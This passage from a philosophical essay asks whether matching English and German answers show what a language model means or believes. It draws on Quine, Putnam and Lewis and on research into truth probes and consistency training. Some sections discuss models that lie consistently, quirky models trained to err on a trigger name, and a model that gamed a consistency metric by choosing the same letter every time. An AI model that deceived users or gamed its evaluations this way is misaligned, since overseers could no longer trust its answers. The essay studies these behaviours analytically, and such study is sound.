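- **Names as answers.** Some questions ask for a name, and the tester replaces or exchanges the names to see whether the answers change accordingly.
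- **Transfer.** The tester supplies a new fact in one language and asks about it in the other.
- **Separate scores.** The tester reports how often wrong or unusual answers match, and how often the system agrees with itself when it gets exactly the same question twice.

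## How much of the meaning the pattern of answers can fix

According to the identification claim, if a system passed even this stronger test on every question anyone could ask in English or German, the pattern of its answers would fix what it means. Judging that claim is easier once we write down what the pattern contains.

Link two questions whenever one is a translation or an allowed rewording of the other. The links sort the questions into classes. One class contains "Is Paris the capital of France?", "Is France's capital Paris?" and *Ist Paris die Hauptstadt von Frankreich?*, and another contains the same questions about Lyon. Write [x] for the class of the question x, and count "yes" and "ja" as 1 and "no" and "nein" as 0. A system f that never fails gives the same answer to every question in a class, so there is a function g from classes to answers such that

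f(x) = g([x])

The wording of a question affects the answer only by determining which class the question belongs to, so all the results fit in a list with one line per class: class 1, yes; class 2, no; and so on. Contrasting questions also show that certain classes, such as those for "Is the ground wet?" and "Is the ground not wet?", get opposite answers. The list shows which questions the system treats alike, but not that class 1 is about Paris. People can see that by reading the questions, but only by relying on what the words mean to them.

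The answers also do not determine which questions have the same meaning. The German word *Freund* can mean "friend" or "boyfriend". If the tester accepts it as a translation of both, a system must give the same answer to "Is he your friend?" and "Is he your boyfriend?" to get a perfect score. To avoid this, the tester has to decide which translations preserve meaning.

### A speaker who swaps "yes" and "no"

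Nora, a hypothetical bilingual speaker, uses "yes" and "ja" to mean no, and "no" and "nein" to mean yes. She scores 100 percent on Todd's test because she makes the same mistake in both languages. She believes that Paris is the capital of France, so when asked whether it is, she answers "no" in English and "nein" in German, which match. Contrasting questions don't reveal this mistake, because her answer still changes whenever the right answer does.

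Other evidence quickly exposes Nora. On 100 easy yes/no questions about facts, a guesser would get about 50 right, but Nora gets none. She must know the answers to get every question wrong, so an interpreter who follows Davidson's principle of charity will conclude that she has "yes" and "no" reversed. She also reveals this when she names Paris as the capital of France, or says "no" to a cup of tea and then drinks it.

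Moral questions are harder to use this way because they often have no agreed answer. If Nora says "no" when someone asks whether to report an embezzler, she may have "yes" and "no" reversed, or she may sympathize with embezzlers. The tester has to work out what Nora means by "no" from her answers to factual questions or from what she does.

Piantadosi and Hill (2022) point out in *Meaning without reference in large language models* that a symbol means "and" only if it combines with the symbols for true and false in the right way. The table shows how Nora answers questions about two statements, A and B.

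| What Nora believes | Is A true? | Is B true? | Are A and B both true? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both are true | "no" | "no" | "no" |
| Only A is true | "no" | "yes" | "yes" |
| Only B is true | "yes" | "no" | "yes" |
| Neither is true | "yes" | "yes" | "yes" |

If we take her answers at face value, she says "yes" to a question joined by "and" whenever she says "yes" to at least one of its parts. That is how "or" works, so she seems confused about "and". To hide that she has swapped "yes" and "no", she would also have to use "and" to mean or, and "or" to mean and.

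Suppose she does this, and also uses "is the capital of" to mean "is not the capital of" and reverses every other description in the same way. "Is Paris the capital of France?" now means, in her usage, "Is Paris not the capital of France?" The answer is no, which she expresses by saying "yes". Her yes/no answers now match everyone else's. A question that begins with "which" would still reveal her different usage, unless she reinterpreted that word too. Answers that would expose a small misreading of a speaker can therefore fail to expose a thorough one.

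### Rabbits and cats

Quine made a similar point about translation in *Word and Object* (1960). A linguist is studying an unknown language when a rabbit runs past and a speaker says "gavagai". The linguist writes down "rabbit", but "gavagai" could also mean "undetached part of a rabbit" or "brief stage in the life of a rabbit". Pointing doesn't help, because anyone who points at a rabbit also points at a part of one and at a stage of one.

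The linguist could point twice and ask whether this is the same gavagai as that. But this requires translating "is the same as", and the speaker's phrase might mean "belongs to the same rabbit as". If the linguist changes the translations of "gavagai" and that phrase together, the speaker's answers fit as well as before. Quine thought this could happen even with whole sentences, so that two translation manuals could both fit everything the speakers do and still give conflicting translations of a particular sentence.

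The philosopher Hilary Putnam gave the idea a mathematical form. Button (2013), in *The Limits of Realism*, illustrates it with two cats, Ajax and Betty, and a third individual, Chad, who is not a cat. He then swaps Ajax and Chad throughout the interpretation without changing the words.

| Expression | Ordinary reading | Swapped reading |
|---|---|---|
| "Ajax" | Ajax | Chad |
| "Betty" | Betty | Betty |
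| "Chad" | Chad | Ajax |
| "is a cat", *ist eine Katze* | true of Ajax and Betty | true of Chad and Betty |

On the ordinary reading, "Ajax is a cat" is true because Ajax is one of the two cats. It is also true on the swapped reading, because "Ajax" refers to Chad and "is a cat" applies to Chad. "Chad is a cat" is false on both readings. Translating the sentences into German doesn't distinguish the readings, because the swap changes what *Katze* applies to in the same way as "cat".

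The method works for any number of objects. Let π be a rule that exchanges objects one for one. An object a belongs to a set S if and only if π(a) belongs to π(S), so every simple sentence keeps its truth value when π is applied to what its terms refer to, and so does every sentence built from simple ones. Three named objects allow 3 × 2 × 1 = 6 readings, and ten allow more than 3.6 million.

Button also describes an argument from a theorem of logic. Any consistent set of sentences in a language of the usual kind has a reading that makes every sentence true and entirely about the whole numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on. So the answers of a system that never contradicted itself could not rule out that it was talking only about numbers. Even if it always said that Berlin was the capital of France, and drew all the consequences, some reading would make this a truth about numbers.

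A tester might ask hypothetical questions, such as whether Ajax would still be a cat if Betty had never been born. Putnam responded by exchanging objects within each imagined situation as well. The philosopher Vann McGee objects that a name should refer to the same individual in every situation, which rules out many of the exchanges. But this rule concerns how to interpret names, and the answers would be the same with or without it.

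Button stresses that Putnam used the argument against a particular view of how language relates to the world, on the grounds that this view led to the absurd result that words have no definite reference.

### Twin Earth

Putnam's best-known example raises a different problem. In 1975 he described Twin Earth, a planet just like ours except that the clear liquid in its lakes and taps is a compound called XYZ instead of H₂O. In 1750, before chemists could tell the liquids apart, an English speaker on Earth and a counterpart on Twin Earth would have answered every question about "water" in the same way. Yet Putnam thought the speaker on Earth was talking about H₂O and the counterpart about XYZ.

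If he was right, two speakers with the same pattern of answers can mean different things, which the identification claim has to rule out. The example also differs from the exchange of Ajax and Chad, because here the liquid around each speaker settles what that speaker refers to.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, describe a similar case for language models, in which a community's texts have the same grammar and statistics as English texts but wildly different meanings. A model trained on these texts would plausibly end up with the same internal numbers and outputs as one trained on English. Hattiangadi and Schoubye infer that the outputs do not respond to meaning. Someone who agrees with Putnam could say instead that the two models mean different things, because their training texts did. On either view, no test of the outputs could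 distinguish the models.

### What a theorem about altered images recovers

In *Self-Supervised Learning with Data Augmentations Provably Isolates Content from Style*, von Kügelgen, Sharma and colleagues (2021) proved a positive mathematical result about a common way to train image networks without labels. The network receives two versions of a picture, such as the original and a copy with altered colours, and is trained to produce similar outputs for both.

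In their model, hidden quantities of two kinds determine each picture. The content, c, is whatever the alterations never change, and the style, s, is whatever they may change. The proof relies on several assumptions:

- The alterations leave the content exactly as it was.
- Each part of the style changes at least some of the time, and can vary freely within some range.
- A smooth, reversible function turns content and style into a picture, so the picture contains all the information about both.
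- The hidden quantities vary continuously, and practically every combination of them can occur.
- The network has unlimited data, training finds the best possible solution, and the designer knows how many numbers the content consists of.

With x for the picture, x̃ for the altered copy and g for the network, the version closest to ordinary practice minimizes

average of ‖g(x) − g(x̃)‖² − H(g(x))

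The first term measures how far apart the two outputs are. H is the entropy, which is higher when the outputs for different pictures are more spread out. Without H, the network could succeed by giving every picture the same output, like the program that always answers "yes".

Under these assumptions, the trained network's output is h(c), where h is a reversible function. The output cannot depend on style, because the two copies would then get different outputs. It also cannot omit any content, because the outputs would then be less spread out than they could be.

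The function h is a relabelling, and the training does not determine which one the network will use. Suppose the content c is a single number, the size of an object, spread evenly between 0 and 1. The network can then output c or 1 − c. Either output is the same for both copies and evenly spread, but c gives large objects high numbers and 1 − c gives them low ones, as in Nora's swap. One object of known size would show which labelling the network used, unless that size was exactly 0.5. But this information has to come from outside the pairs of pictures, and when the content is several numbers there are many more possible relabellings.

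The researchers tested the theorem on artificial data with five content and five style variables, and could recover the content almost perfectly from the network's output. They also trained networks on computer-generated pictures of seven objects, then tried to identify the object from the output. On a scale where 1 is perfect, they scored 0.42 when training altered only the colours, 0.14 when it only cropped the pictures to small pieces, and 1.00 when it did both.

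Von Kügelgen and colleagues conclude that the choice of alterations implicitly decides what counts as content, just as a tester's choice of translations does.

Their experiments did not involve language, and language fits the theorem's assumptions poorly. Words do not vary continuously, and whether translation preserves meaning exactly is one of the points in dispute. The theorem is useful as a best case. Even with perfect translations and unlimited data, a system trained this way would recover what the translations share only up to a relabelling.

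### Causes and natural kinds

The obvious way to choose between readings is to look at what causes people to use a word. Cats often cause people to say "cat", and cherries seldom do. Button accepts that such a constraint would rule out many of Putnam's alternative readings, but notes that it can't show which number a word refers to, since numbers don't cause anything, and that it is notoriously hard to say which causes count. For example, a toy or a picture can also make a child say "cat".

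Samples also leave meaning partly open. In the 1997 paper *Putnam's Paradox*, van Fraassen considers a rule that an interpretation must match every judgment speakers have actually made about whether something is water. Speakers can only have judged finitely many things, so if the world contains infinitely many, the rule leaves infinitely many that an interpretation could count either way.

Van Duijn and colleagues describe an argument by Mandelkern and Linzen that a language model trained only on text may inherit reference from the people who wrote that text. The model has never encountered a cat, but its word "cat" may refer to cats because those people have. For example, suppose Lucy has never heard of the mathematician Peano until she reads on an unreliable website that he proved the incompleteness of arithmetic, which Gödel proved. When Lucy repeats the claim, she says something false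 about Peano, so she must be referring to him, although her only belief about him is wrong.

If this is right, the history of a model's words settles what they refer to, so the language test is not needed for that. A model could refer to Paris while giving conflicting answers about it, as Pierre did with London. But relying on history alone can lead to odd conclusions. If history fixed the meaning of "yes", a model that answered as Nora does at first would be wrong about nearly everything, even though it named Paris when asked for the capital of France. The consistency of its errors would be a good reason to think it used "yes" differently.

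David Lewis proposed a different constraint in *Putnam's Paradox* (1984). He argues that some things are better candidates for reference than others because they correspond to real similarities and differences in nature. His example of a poor candidate is an object made up of the coffee in his cup, the ink in a sentence, a nearby sparrow and his left shoe. The best interpretation balances making the speaker's beliefs true with assigning natural referents to the words. Cats are therefore a better referent for "cat" than a jumble of cats and cherries. The constraint would probably also rule out the reading on which "cat" means everything that is not a cat, since teapots, numbers and rivers have little in common.

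Putnam's general objection to such proposals is that if someone adds the sentence "words refer to natural kinds" to their theory, he can reinterpret "natural kinds" along with all the other words, and the sentence comes out true on the strange reading too. Lewis answers that the constraint requires the referents to actually be natural, whatever anyone says about them, and not just that this sentence come out true. This seems right, since redefining "tonne" would not make a weak bridge satisfy a rule that bridges must bear ten tonnes.

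However, Lewis concedes in a footnote that Quine's stages and undetached parts are hardly worse candidates than rabbits, so his proposal handles Putnam's cherries better than "gavagai". Button adds that nothing guarantees a single best interpretation. A further problem for Todd's purpose is that "should" may not correspond to any natural division, in which case a tester could not use naturalness to choose between two readings of it.

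If Lewis is right, consistent answers can help fix what a system means, but only together with facts about the world that the answers don't contain. This conclusion is weaker than the identification claim.

### Meaning as a role among other concepts

So far the problem has been to connect words to things. Piantadosi and Hill think reference is only one optional part of meaning, and a concept's meaning comes mainly from its relations to other concepts. A postage stamp could be made of glass, be larger than a house, or exist only online, and it would still be a stamp because someone pays for it and uses it to have a letter delivered. People also use words such as "justice" that have no obvious referent, and can think about a perpetual motion machine even though none could exist.

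This reply comes closer than the others to defending the identification claim. If meaning consists of relations between concepts, a pattern of answers might reveal much of it. But Todd's test only compares answers to different versions of the same question. To find out whether a system has the concept of a stamp, a tester would also have to ask whether stamps cost money, what they are for, and whether a letter could arrive without one. A system might treat "stamp" and *Briefmarke* alike in every question and still have an impoverished or peculiar concept. Piantadosi and Hill would also look at the model's internal states, because they define a concept's role by how those states relate to one another.

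Hattiangadi and Schoubye reply that one structure can have many uses. An electronic circuit called an AND gate gives a high voltage only when both its inputs are high. The circuit follows the rules for "and" if high stands for true, but if high stands for false, it follows the rules for "or", just as Nora's "and" did. The voltages could equally represent whether two lights are on. They therefore argue that even if a model uses "and" according to the rules of logic, the word means "and" only if the phrases it connects already mean something.

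This shows that the structure of one small part is not enough to fix meaning. The answer is less clear for an entire network of concepts, because a larger network has fewer natural interpretations. An AND gate could stand for almost anything with two states, but few subjects have the same structure as everything people say about stamps, letters, money and postal workers. Twin Earth is still a counterexample for an entire network, since "water" has the same role on both planets but refers to different substances. Piantadosi and Hill can accept this difference and say that most of the meaning is the same.

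### People are in the same position

Quine and Putnam don't mention machines in any of their arguments. Swapping Ajax and Chad works just as well on a person's answers, and the person cannot rule out the swap by saying "I mean Ajax", because that sentence contains the same name. Anyone who concludes from these arguments that language models mean nothing by their words must therefore conclude the same about people.

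Few would accept that. Lewis thinks we know something is wrong with an argument that makes reference so indeterminate, even before we find the mistake. If people do refer to cats, something besides the pattern of their answers must make this so, perhaps their contact with cats, the naturalness of cats as a kind, or their intentions. More answers in more languages will not by themselves settle whether language models have the same thing, or something else that fixes what their words refer to.

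These arguments are compatible with the claim that consistent answers are evidence that a speaker means something. Nora and both speakers in the Twin Earth example do mean something by their answers. Each case shows that a tester could be wrong about what a consistent speaker means.

### Five positions on language models

In *Do Language Models Have Semantics?*, Søgaard (2025) sorts the published views on models into five positions. Some grant models only inferential semantics, which concerns how pieces of text relate to one another, while others also grant them referential semantics, which connects text to the world. The table's last column shows what each position implies for Todd's test.

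| Position | What models have | What a pass would show |
|---|---|---|
| Form only | Patterns of words without meaning | Skill with those patterns |
| Inference only | Relations between sentences, but no reference | Part of the meaning, if the questions also test those relations |
| Reference through structure | Both, because their internal structure resembles the world's | Indirect evidence of the structure |
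| Reference through history | Both, because their words come from people who refer to things | Little about reference, which the history already settles |
| Reference in chatbots only | Reference only after training on human feedback | Something different for a chatbot and for the model it was made from |

Søgaard thinks the first two positions differ little. He argues that models are too small to memorize all their training text, so they must have learned to infer what comes next, and that anyone who accepts this has accepted inferential semantics. Searle would presumably disagree, since he thinks a program could make all the right inferences without understanding any of them.

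Søgaard rejects the position that only chatbots refer. Suppose a developer trains a model on human feedback, but the model was already so good that the training changes nothing. The models before and after training are identical, yet on this position only the second refers to anything. Søgaard calls this absurd, but it is less absurd than it looks. Two banknotes can be physically identical even though only one is genuine, because a forger printed the other. Twin Earth suggests that reference can depend on history in the same way. Søgaard has a better objection to relying on history alone. Even a model that had learned only to put capital letters after full stops would have the required connection to human writers.

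Anyone who holds that structure can supply reference has to answer Putnam's argument that one set of things can always be matched with another. Søgaard replies that the match is not arbitrary, because the distances between a model's internal representations are fixed. Suppose the distances between three points in a model are proportional to the distances between Paris, Berlin and Madrid. The points can be paired with the cities in only one way, because the three distances are all different. This is a good reply if the model's distances stand for distances on the ground and not for some contrived relation between the cities, but assuming they do requires something like Lewis's preference for natural relations.

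Søgaard settles on a sixth position, that internal structure and external history both contribute to meaning, perhaps in different proportions for different words. Colour words might depend more on structure and names more on history. If so, consistent answers would be much stronger evidence of meaning for some words than for others, and a single consistency score would mix the two. Researchers have not agreed on any of this. According to van Duijn and colleagues, about half of the language technology researchers in a 2022 survey thought that a model trained only on text could understand language in some non-trivial sense.

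### The argument that a model's outputs are meaningless

Hattiangadi and Schoubye defend a version of the first position. They argue that words have a meaning on a particular occasion only if the speaker has the right kind of intentions, and that language models have none.

To support the first premise, they describe a woman called Sita who sees something stuck in a window and says "A bat is stuck in the window," thinking it is the flying animal. Everyone else can see that it is a piece of sports equipment. Most people would say that Sita's statement is false, although it would be true if "bat" had the meaning her listeners naturally assume. So her intention seems to determine which kind of bat she is talking about. They extend this to all words, because even an unambiguous English word could mean something else in another possible language, and the speaker must be using one language rather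 than the other.

They support the second premise with facts about how models work. A model breaks text into pieces and gives each piece a number, and the number for "bat" is the same in both senses. Training rewards the model for predicting pieces of text, not for expressing beliefs. They also point out that a model picks its words partly at random and can contradict itself when asked the same question again.

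Some of this evidence is weaker than they suggest. A word's number is the same across contexts only when the text enters the model. Schüle (2024) explains in *On the Semantics of Large Language Models* that current networks go on to represent a word differently in different contexts, such as "play" in "the children play" and in "theatrical play". Random choice doesn't have to produce contradictions, since some recent models answer identical prompts almost identically.

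Hattiangadi and Schoubye do not require intentions to be conscious or easy to put into words. On their account, an internal concept need only play the right role in explaining what the speaker says. It seems researchers could look for such concepts in a model, but Hattiangadi and Schoubye answer that the model's numbers could represent anything, from sentences to the brain activity of a fish. The same could be said of the firing of neurons, though, so Sita's concepts also need something to connect them to bats.

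If the argument succeeds, Todd's evidence claim fails, because no score could show that a model means anything. Consistent answers would still be useful. Hattiangadi and Schoubye accept that people learn from a model's outputs by treating them as if a competent speaker had written them, as someone might read a sentence in the trail of an ant crawling across sand. A high consistency score would show that English and German readers who read the outputs this way would get the same information.

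Translation can also help test Hattiangadi and Schoubye's narrower claim that nothing in a model determines which kind of bat it is writing about. German uses *Fledermaus* for the animal and *Schläger* for the sports equipment. A tester could have a model write stories in which a bat gets stuck in a window, then ask it to translate each story and say whether the bat is alive. If it wrote *Fledermaus* and "yes" when the plot required the animal, and *Schläger* and "no" when the plot required the equipment, something in the model would be distinguishing the two senses. Hattiangadi and Schoubye could still reply that *Fledermaus* is just another string of letters for a reader to interpret.

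## Meaning, belief and answers trained to agree

A model may not believe what it says, even if it means something by its words and its English and German answers always match. A stable answer could be evidence of what the sentence means, what the speaker intends to convey, or what the speaker believes. These usually coincide in ordinary conversation, but not when the speaker is lying.

### The consistent liar

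*Meaning* (Grice, 1957) contrasts two uses of the word "means". If someone says "Those spots mean measles" and the patient does not have measles, the statement is false. But three rings on a bus's bell can mean that the bus is full even when the conductor is mistaken and there are empty seats. Words have meaning in this second sense.

According to Grice, a speaker means something in this sense if they intend their utterance to have an effect on an audience, such as a new belief, and intend the audience's recognition of that intention to help produce the effect. Suppose someone shows a man a photograph of his wife with a lover. The photograph would make him suspicious even if he had found it by accident, so on Grice's account the person who shows it does not mean anything by it. A drawing of the same scene would convince him only if he realized that the artist was trying to tell him something,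 so the artist does mean something by the drawing.

Speakers can have such intentions without believing what they say. Suppose Rolf, a bilingual cashier, has taken money from the till. Asked whether he took it, he answers "no" in English and "nein" in German. Both answers mean that he did not take the money, and he wants people to think so, but he believes that he did. He also passes with reworded and contrasting questions, because he works out what each question means before he decides how to lie. Since his lie is as stable under translation as the truth would be, the language test can at best show what his sentences mean and what he intends to convey, not what he believes.

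Nora uses "no" to mean yes, so she would give the same two answers if she had taken the money and wanted to confess. We can detect her unusual usage by asking easy factual questions, because she gets them all wrong, but this test won't detect Rolf's lying, because he lies only about the theft.

Detectives catch liars in contradictions because a complicated story is hard to tell the same way twice, but a flat denial requires no memory of earlier answers. A model could give the same denial in a thousand separate conversations by following a simple rule. An honest witness with a poor memory might be less consistent than Rolf.

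A model that plays a character raises a similar problem. If a user tells a model to answer as an astronomer from the year 1300, it may say in both languages that the Sun goes round the Earth. An actor who says "I killed the king" on stage does not intend the audience to believe that the actor is a murderer. If the model is like the actor, its matching answers show what the sentences mean and what the astronomer believes, but not what the model believes or intends to convey.

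A tester may not know that a model is playing a role. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* describes models trained to make systematic errors whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt. A tester who happened to put "Bob" in every question could mistake those errors for the model's settled view. However, simple classifiers that used the models' internal activity instead of their answers usually still found the right answer.

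### Searching for beliefs inside a model

Those classifiers suggest a way round the liar, but researchers usually train them on questions with known answers. In 2022 a team proposed a method that needs no answers at all, only a consistency condition. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, call it contrast-consistent search. It works as follows:

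1. Turn each yes/no question into a pair of texts, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No".
2. Give both texts to the model and record its internal activity for each as a vector.
3. Subtract the average "Yes" vector from every "Yes" vector, and do the same for "No", so that the difference between the two words does not dominate.
4. Train a probe, a small program that turns a vector into the probability that the text is true. Call the two probabilities p⁺ and p⁻.

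Training makes the following quantity as small as possible, averaged over all the questions:

[p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term is 0 when the two probabilities add up to 1, as they should for a statement and its negation. The second prevents the probe from giving every text a probability of 0.5. The two terms total 0.01 for probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and 0.25 for probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5.

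Burns and colleagues tested six models on ten sets of questions. Leaving out one model that had been trained on most of these sets, the probes were right 71.2 percent of the time on average, compared with 67.2 percent for the models' own answers. A probe trained on the correct answers reached 83.7 percent. The researchers also tried to mislead the models by starting the prompt with wrongly answered questions. This had little effect on most models, but the accuracy of UnifiedQA's answers fell from 80.4 to 70.9 percent. Its probe remained as accurate as before, so the probe seemed to pick up information that was missing from the model's answers.

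Burns and colleagues argued that few features of a model other than truth would satisfy the condition. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that any yes/no feature of the questions can satisfy it. For example, let h be 1 if the question has an even number of letters and 0 if it does not. A probe with p⁺ = h and p⁻ = 1 − h then satisfies the condition.

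- The first term is [h − (1 − (1 − h))]² = [h − h]² = 0.
- The second term is min(h, 1 − h)² = 0, because either h or 1 − h is always 0.

The total cannot be less than 0, so this probe is perfect by the method's standard. It answers "yes" to both "Are cats mammals?" and "Are cats insects?", since each has 14 letters. A second theorem covers imperfect probes. Under a slightly corrected version of the condition, one can reverse a probe's answers to any chosen questions without changing its score.

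The proof shows that bad probes exist but doesn't show that training will find them. A model's internal activity may not even record the number of letters in a form that the probe can use. Farquhar and colleagues therefore ran experiments on classifying film reviews as positive or negative. They added "Banana" to the end of half the prompts and "Shed" to the rest. The probes' accuracy on the reviews fell to chance, and many probes identified the added word every time.

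In another experiment, the prompt included the opinion of a character called Alice, and the probes predicted her opinion instead of the tone of the review. Farquhar and colleagues caution that these probes may only have detected whether the same word, "positive" or "negative", appeared twice. A subtler version avoided this problem by explaining that Alice dislikes capitalism and always gives the wrong topic for texts about companies, without including her answer to the final question. Almost half of the probes predicted her wrong answers about companies. As in the language test, the method had found a character's consistent view.

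The method removes the most prominent difference between the paired texts, their wording. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) traces the fault to the implicit assumption that the next most prominent difference is knowledge.

### What a consistency condition can rule out

The same reasoning applies to Todd's test. There are 2²⁰, or about a million, ways to answer 20 unrelated yes/no questions, and a system could give any of these sets of answers consistently in both languages. A system that tossed a coin for every answer would match on all 20 questions only about once in a million attempts, so passing is strong evidence against answers that vary at random with the wording. But the million possible sets include Rolf's lies, the astronomer's mistakes and the honest answers of a well-informed speaker, and consistency is not evidence for any one of these over the others.

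Stricter conditions would reduce the number of patterns. For example, a tester could require that whenever "A and B" is marked true, A is too. Farquhar and colleagues expect such conditions to rule out silly features like the banana but not the beliefs of simulated people, because those beliefs are also logically related to one another. Burns has suggested that a model would contain only a few such sets of beliefs, so researchers could list them and pick out the model's own. Farquhar and colleagues doubt that there are so few, because keeping track of what many political groups, cultures and famous people believe helps a model predict text from the internet.

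### Four requirements for belief

If consistency is not enough to identify a belief, other criteria are needed. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) proposes four requirements for an internal signal to count as belief-like, each of which can be met to a greater or lesser degree.

| Requirement | What the signal has to do | What consistent answers across wordings contribute |
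|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Mark most easy statements correctly as true or false | Nothing, since errors can be consistent |
| Coherence | Stay the same under rewording, reverse under negation, and work for combinations such as "A and B" | Evidence on rewording only |
| Uniformity | Work in the same way for different subjects, such as cities and numbers | Little, since different mechanisms could produce the answers |
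| Use | Help determine what the model writes | Nothing directly |

Consistency across wordings addresses only part of one requirement, and only indirectly, because the requirements concern internal signals and Todd's test concerns answers. Herrmann and Levinstein consider even full coherence too weak by itself, since a signal that tracked what most Westerners believe could be coherent without being the model's own belief.

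Accuracy is not enough either. Herrmann and Levinstein had earlier examined probes that were more than 80 percent accurate on common facts. When they added negated sentences, such as "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy fell to between 40 and 60 percent. The probes had tracked something that correlated with truth only in the original sentences.

Researchers can test whether a model uses the signal by changing it and checking whether the model's answer changes. Suppose a model recommends an umbrella to someone going out in the rain, who could instead take a newspaper or an apple. The researchers alter the model's internal activity so that "umbrellas help keep people dry" registers as false. If the model now recommends the newspaper, it was probably relying on that signal.

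This requirement is the most helpful for detecting lies. Suppose Rolf says he did not take the money, but he knows where he hid it and will steer the police away from it. Herrmann and Levinstein point out that true beliefs are as useful to a deceptive model as to an honest one. A liar's belief should therefore affect what the liar does, even though the liar's answers deny it.

Herrmann and Levinstein doubt that anyone can find a model's beliefs from its behaviour alone. One reason is that economists can learn what people expect by paying them for accurate forecasts, but a model has no use for the money. Another is that models do little except produce text. This second reason has weakened since 2024, because models now write and run programs over many steps. A tester could check whether a model that denies knowing about a bug goes on to work around it.

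### Training for consistency

So far the matching answers have been a by-product of training for other purposes. Developers can also train a model directly to give matching answers, because users of a multilingual product want reliable answers. *Post-Training Language Models for Crosslingual Consistency* (Liu, Qi and colleagues, 2026) defines consistency with a square of arrows much like Todd's. It compares the model's answers to an English question with those obtained by translating the question into another language, collecting the model's response and translating that response back into English.

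Direct consistency optimization adjusts the probabilities of the possible answers. It needs matching questions and candidate answers in two languages, but no one has to mark the right answer. If the translations are exact and both languages have equal weight, each answer's new probability is ideally proportional to the product of its old probabilities in the two languages.

Suppose a model asked for the capital of Italy gives Rome 90 percent and Milan 10 percent in English, but Rome 40 percent and Milan 60 percent in Swahili. Multiplying each city's two probabilities gives 0.36 for Rome and 0.06 for Milan. Scaled to add up to 1, these become 86 and 14 percent in both languages. The more confident language has more influence, which tends to help because models are usually more confident when they are right. But a confident mistake can also spread. If the Swahili probabilities had been 5 percent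 for Rome and 95 percent for Milan, Milan would have ended up with 68 percent in both languages.

Liu and colleagues scored consistency on a scale up to 100 by comparing how a model ranks the candidate answers in each language. On general knowledge questions, training the model Qwen2.5-14B on English and one other language at a time raised its average consistency score from 68.6 to 81.2. Its accuracy rose by 1.6 points in English and 8.5 points in the other languages.

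Accuracy does not always improve. In an experiment with English and Swahili, the researchers varied how strongly training pulled each language towards the other. Consistency started at 49.4.

| Setting | Consistency after training | Change in English accuracy | Change in Swahili accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal pull | 59.2 | −4.8 points | +2.3 points |
| Stronger pull on English | 59.5 | −11.7 points | +0.2 points |
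| Stronger pull on Swahili | 56.6 | Slight rise | +4.2 points |

The setting with the highest consistency also did the most damage to the English answers, so someone choosing by consistency scores alone would have picked it.

In *A Systematic Evaluation of Cross-Lingual Consistency Enhancement Methods in Multilingual Language Models* (September 2026), Qi, Wang and colleagues compared four methods on three models and three sets of questions. Direct consistency optimization raised consistency in every case, by 6.2 to 20.4 points. Training a model towards the answer it gives in the most languages also raised consistency wherever it could be applied, but by at most 2.4 points. Three of the five researchers had helped develop direct consistency optimization, but the team used the same data and settings for all the methods.

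One of their results is a real example of a system passing a consistency test by ignoring the question. Altering the internal activity of the model Aya while it answered multiple-choice questions raised its consistency by 26.5 points but lowered its accuracy by 27.2 points, to about the level of guessing. The model had begun to choose nearly the same letter every time.

Training for consistency might also remove differences that should remain. Qi and colleagues give the example of whether to tip in a restaurant, a question an English speaker would usually answer "yes" and a Japanese speaker "no". They found that direct consistency optimization caused no general loss of accuracy on multiple-choice questions about local customs and facts. But when models wrote their own answers to questions about everyday life, accuracy in languages other than English sometimes fell, by up to 4.3 points.

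### Whether a trained pass is still evidence

One could argue that matching answers provide very little evidence of meaning once a developer has rewarded a system for giving them. A match is evidence of meaning only if systems that mean nothing would match less often, and the training may have removed that difference.

But people also learn to be consistent through correction. A child in a bilingual family may call a fox a "dog" in English and *Fuchs* in German until a parent objects. We would not call the child's later, consistent answers meaningless just because the parent caused them. Herrmann and Levinstein make a similar point about prediction, arguing that it is a mistake to infer how a system achieves a goal from what it was trained to do. A model trained to predict text may keep track of the truth because this helps it predict, and a model trained to give matching answers may do so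 by forming a single view of each question.

After consistency training, matching answers to the trained questions are no longer evidence that the model has a single view, but the training does not show that the model lacks one. To find out, a tester can use rewordings and languages that were absent from the consistency training, as long as the model had already learned those languages. The improvement in consistency should carry over if the model has formed a more unified view, and largely disappear if it has only learned to coordinate its answers on familiar material.

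Results are mixed on whether consistency training carries over to new questions. Liu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-14B on 390 microeconomics questions, and its consistency rose by 10 to 11 points on anatomy, genetics and mathematics, but the languages and the multiple-choice format stayed the same. Qi and colleagues found almost no useful transfer from sentence-completion to multiple-choice questions. Direct consistency optimization still raised consistency by 4 to 7 points when models were trained on one set of multiple-choice questions and tested on another. The models may therefore have learned partly how to rank the letters A to D, which has little to do with what the models mean.

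*Cross-lingual Self-Consistency for Multilingual Reasoning with Language Models* (Elhady, Agirre and Artetxe, 2026) comes closest to the test with new languages. The model itself translated 1,000 English mathematics problems, as in Todd's proposal, then answered each one 32 times in each of ten languages. In training, the reward for each answer was the logarithm of its share of the 320 answers to that problem. If 240 of the answers were "18", each of those received log 0.75, or −0.29, while an answer that appeared 16 times received log 0.05, or −3.0.

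This reward does not depend on whether the answers are correct, so a model that answered "7" to every problem would earn log 1, or 0, the highest possible reward. In practice the models became more accurate, and the largest one's average accuracy rose from 55.2 to 76.9 percent.

When the researchers trained a medium-sized model only on Bengali and French, its accuracy rose by 15.7 points in those languages and by 18.2 points in languages absent from the training. This is encouraging, but they did not report consistency separately for the new languages. Some of the gain may also have a simpler cause than better reasoning. Before training, the model scored 40.2 percent in Spanish, below the 48.8 percent of a much smaller model from the same family, so a problem such as the form of its answers may have lowered its score.

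A more decisive experiment would be to train a model for consistency on factual questions in English, German and Spanish, then test it on moral questions in Thai and Swahili. The tester would compare it with a copy without this training, include contrasting questions to catch a model that always gives the same answer, and look for unusual answers that recur across languages. Even a clear success would show only that the model's answers had become more unified, and a liar like Rolf could unify his lies in the same way.

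### Models' reports about themselves

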